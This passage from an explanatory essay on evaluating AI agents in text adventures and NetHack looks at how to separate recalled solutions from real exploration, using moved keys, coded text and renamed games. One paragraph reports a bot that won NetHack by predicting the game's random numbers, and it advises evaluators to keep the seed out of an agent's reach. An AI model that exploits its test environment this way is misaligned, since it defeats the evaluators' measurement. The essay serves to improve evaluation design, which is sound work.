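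| How a kind of monster behaves | yes | no |
| How the game builds levels | yes | no |
| Where the stairs and hidden doors are in this dungeon | no | yes |
| Which monsters are nearby now | no | yes |

The win is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can discover a map and act on what it finds over a very long game, but it is no evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar rules. Access to the source code is not unusual in NetHack, since *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) calls reading it practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts.

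Knowing the rules of NetHack was not enough for earlier models to play it well. In BALROG's test on the *NetHack Learning Environment*, which counts ascension as 100% progress, OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average at 1.57%. Kenny reported in *Vaguely Aligned* in January 2026 that newer models also struggled to navigate the game's generated dungeons. Kenny observes that a model may explain well how to manage an inventory and then fail to do it.

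A generated map also stays secret only if the agent can't predict it. Ryan and colleagues report that a bot won NetHack in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, a trick the game's maintainers quickly blocked. An evaluator who gives an agent the source code should keep the random seed out of its reach.

GPT-6 Astra's success rate is as uncertain as that of James's agent. If the attempts stopped because the third one succeeded, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of winning runs from about 1% to 84%. Ryan and colleagues describe the wins by bots and AI agents as narrow, involving lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. They were promoting their own company's system, which finds a winning path on nearly 80% of seeds within five minutes. Their point about sample size is fair, although searching for a winning path is a different achievement from surviving an unknown dungeon in one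 life.

ARC-AGI-3 provides stronger evidence than text adventures that GPT-6 Astra can work out rules. It is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, some of which its organisers keep private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it also used fewer actions than the median person tested. The model is unlikely to have achieved these results by recalling solutions. The gap between the two scores also suggests that much of the shortfall in the notes-only condition was due to memory rather than an inability to discover the rules.

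However, testing a hosted model in a private environment sends the game's text to the company that runs the model, so the evaluator has to trust that company not to train on the text.

### Moving the key

An evaluator can alter a famous game to measure recall as well as avoid it. Suppose the house were a well-known game with the key in the wardrobe. An agent remembers this with probability r and otherwise searches at random, never checking the same place twice.

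In the original game, the key is in the wardrobe, one of three containers. An agent that remembers this opens one container, and an agent that doesn't opens two on average. If r is the probability that the agent remembers, the overall average is 2 − r. The evaluator then moves the key to the drawer or the cupboard, with equal probability. An agent that remembers the old position opens the wardrobe first and then needs another 1.5 openings on average, for a total of 2.5. An agent that doesn't remember still needs two, so the overall average becomes 2 + r/2.

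The average number of openings differs between the two versions by 1.5r, where r is the share of runs in which the agent remembers the solution. If an agent averages 1.4 openings in the original game and 2.3 in the altered one, the difference is 0.9 and r is 0.6, so the agent appears to remember the solution in 60% of runs.

The calculation assumes that only memory would make the agent prefer the wardrobe. If common sense also favours it, an agent that has never seen the game will produce a similar difference. The altered ALFWorld tasks described earlier have this ambiguity, because an object moved from a kitchen counter to a bedroom drawer is no longer where either common sense or memory would suggest.

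An altered game also puts an agent that remembers the original at a disadvantage, because it wastes a command on the wardrobe and an agent new to the game doesn't. This is useful if the evaluator wants to know how quickly an agent gives up a false belief, but unfair if the altered score is supposed to measure exploration alone. Changing a human-written game can also require its source code, and the evaluator has to replay the new solution to make sure the game can still be completed.

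### Playing without the words

Reinforcement-learning agents from before language models could not have read a walkthrough. They learned solutions by playing one game thousands of times, so they may not have used its language at all. Yao and colleagues tested this in 2021 by removing the meaning from the text.

The agent, DRRN, chose from a list of admissible actions. It learned a value Q(o, a) for taking action a after observation o. Training moved this value towards r + γ max Q(o′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The researchers compared four versions of the agent on 12 Jericho games, with three training runs per game.

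| Version | What the agent received | Average final score | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the full text | 21% | 38% |
| Location only | the room's name, with commands still in words | 12% | 35% |
| Codes | a fixed random code for each text and each command | 25% | 39% |
| Prediction | the full text, with extra training to work out which command caused a change | 23% | 40% |

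When codes replace the game's text, the codes for "You are in the living room" and "You are in the living room with a lamp" have nothing in common. A person would find such a game unplayable. The agent did as well as before except in *Zork I*, where its final score was lower than the standard agent's.

A single game, *Pentari*, accounts for 86% of the four-point lead for codes. Without it, the two versions average about 20% each. Even a tie is surprising, but the agent could learn the value of each code by trial and error, without knowing, for example, that a lamp gives light.

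The version with only location names shows that the agent needed the text to tell situations apart, whether or not it understood the words. Its best scores were almost as high as those of the other versions, but it could not reach them reliably. A room's name doesn't reveal whether the player has already moved the rug, so the agent couldn't always distinguish situations that called for different commands.

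Yao and colleagues blame the test conditions. The agents were trained and tested on the same game, and the list of admissible actions left few enough choices to memorise. The main result held when the random seed varied between episodes, with the standard, code and prediction versions all averaging around 17%.

The agents did differ when moved to another game. The researchers kept the part of each *Zork I* agent that processed text and retrained the rest on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. The prediction version scored about 1 point out of 7, while the version with codes scored about 0.3. No agent trained from scratch had averaged more than about 0.4, even after 100,000 steps. Some knowledge of language therefore helped in a new game, although the standard agent transferred even worse than the one with codes. The researchers recommend training on one set of games and testing on another.

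### The same control for a language model

A language model depends on words much more than DRRN did, so replacing them all with codes would almost certainly lower its score. The drop would be hard to interpret, because codes take away both the model's memory of the game and its common sense. An evaluator can separate these by removing meaning in stages:

| Version | Opening the wardrobe | What still helps the agent |
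|---|---|---|
| Original | `open wardrobe` | recall, common sense, grammar |
| Renamed | `open locker`, in a house that has become a ship | common sense, grammar |
| Invented nouns | `open ghargh` | grammar and the meaning of verbs |
| Codes | `0x3a04` | recognising a text it has seen before |

The harness can use a fixed dictionary to translate the game's text before the model reads it, and to translate the model's commands back before they reach the parser. Every name must stay the same throughout the run, or the agent will face a memory problem that the original game didn't have.

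A lower score in the renamed version would suggest that the agent had relied on recognising the game. But the new names may also make the puzzles harder, for instance if a ship's locker is a less obvious place for a key. The evaluator can estimate this effect by renaming a newly written game that the model can't have seen. Suppose renaming lowers an agent's score from 80% to 50% in the famous game and from 45% to 40% in the new one. Harder puzzles would then explain about 5 of the 30 points lost in the famous game, and the other 25 would probably be due to recall.

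That figure could still be too low. A model that knows *Zork I* well might recognise the game even when the setting is changed to a ship, because the rooms connect the same way and the puzzles come in the same order.
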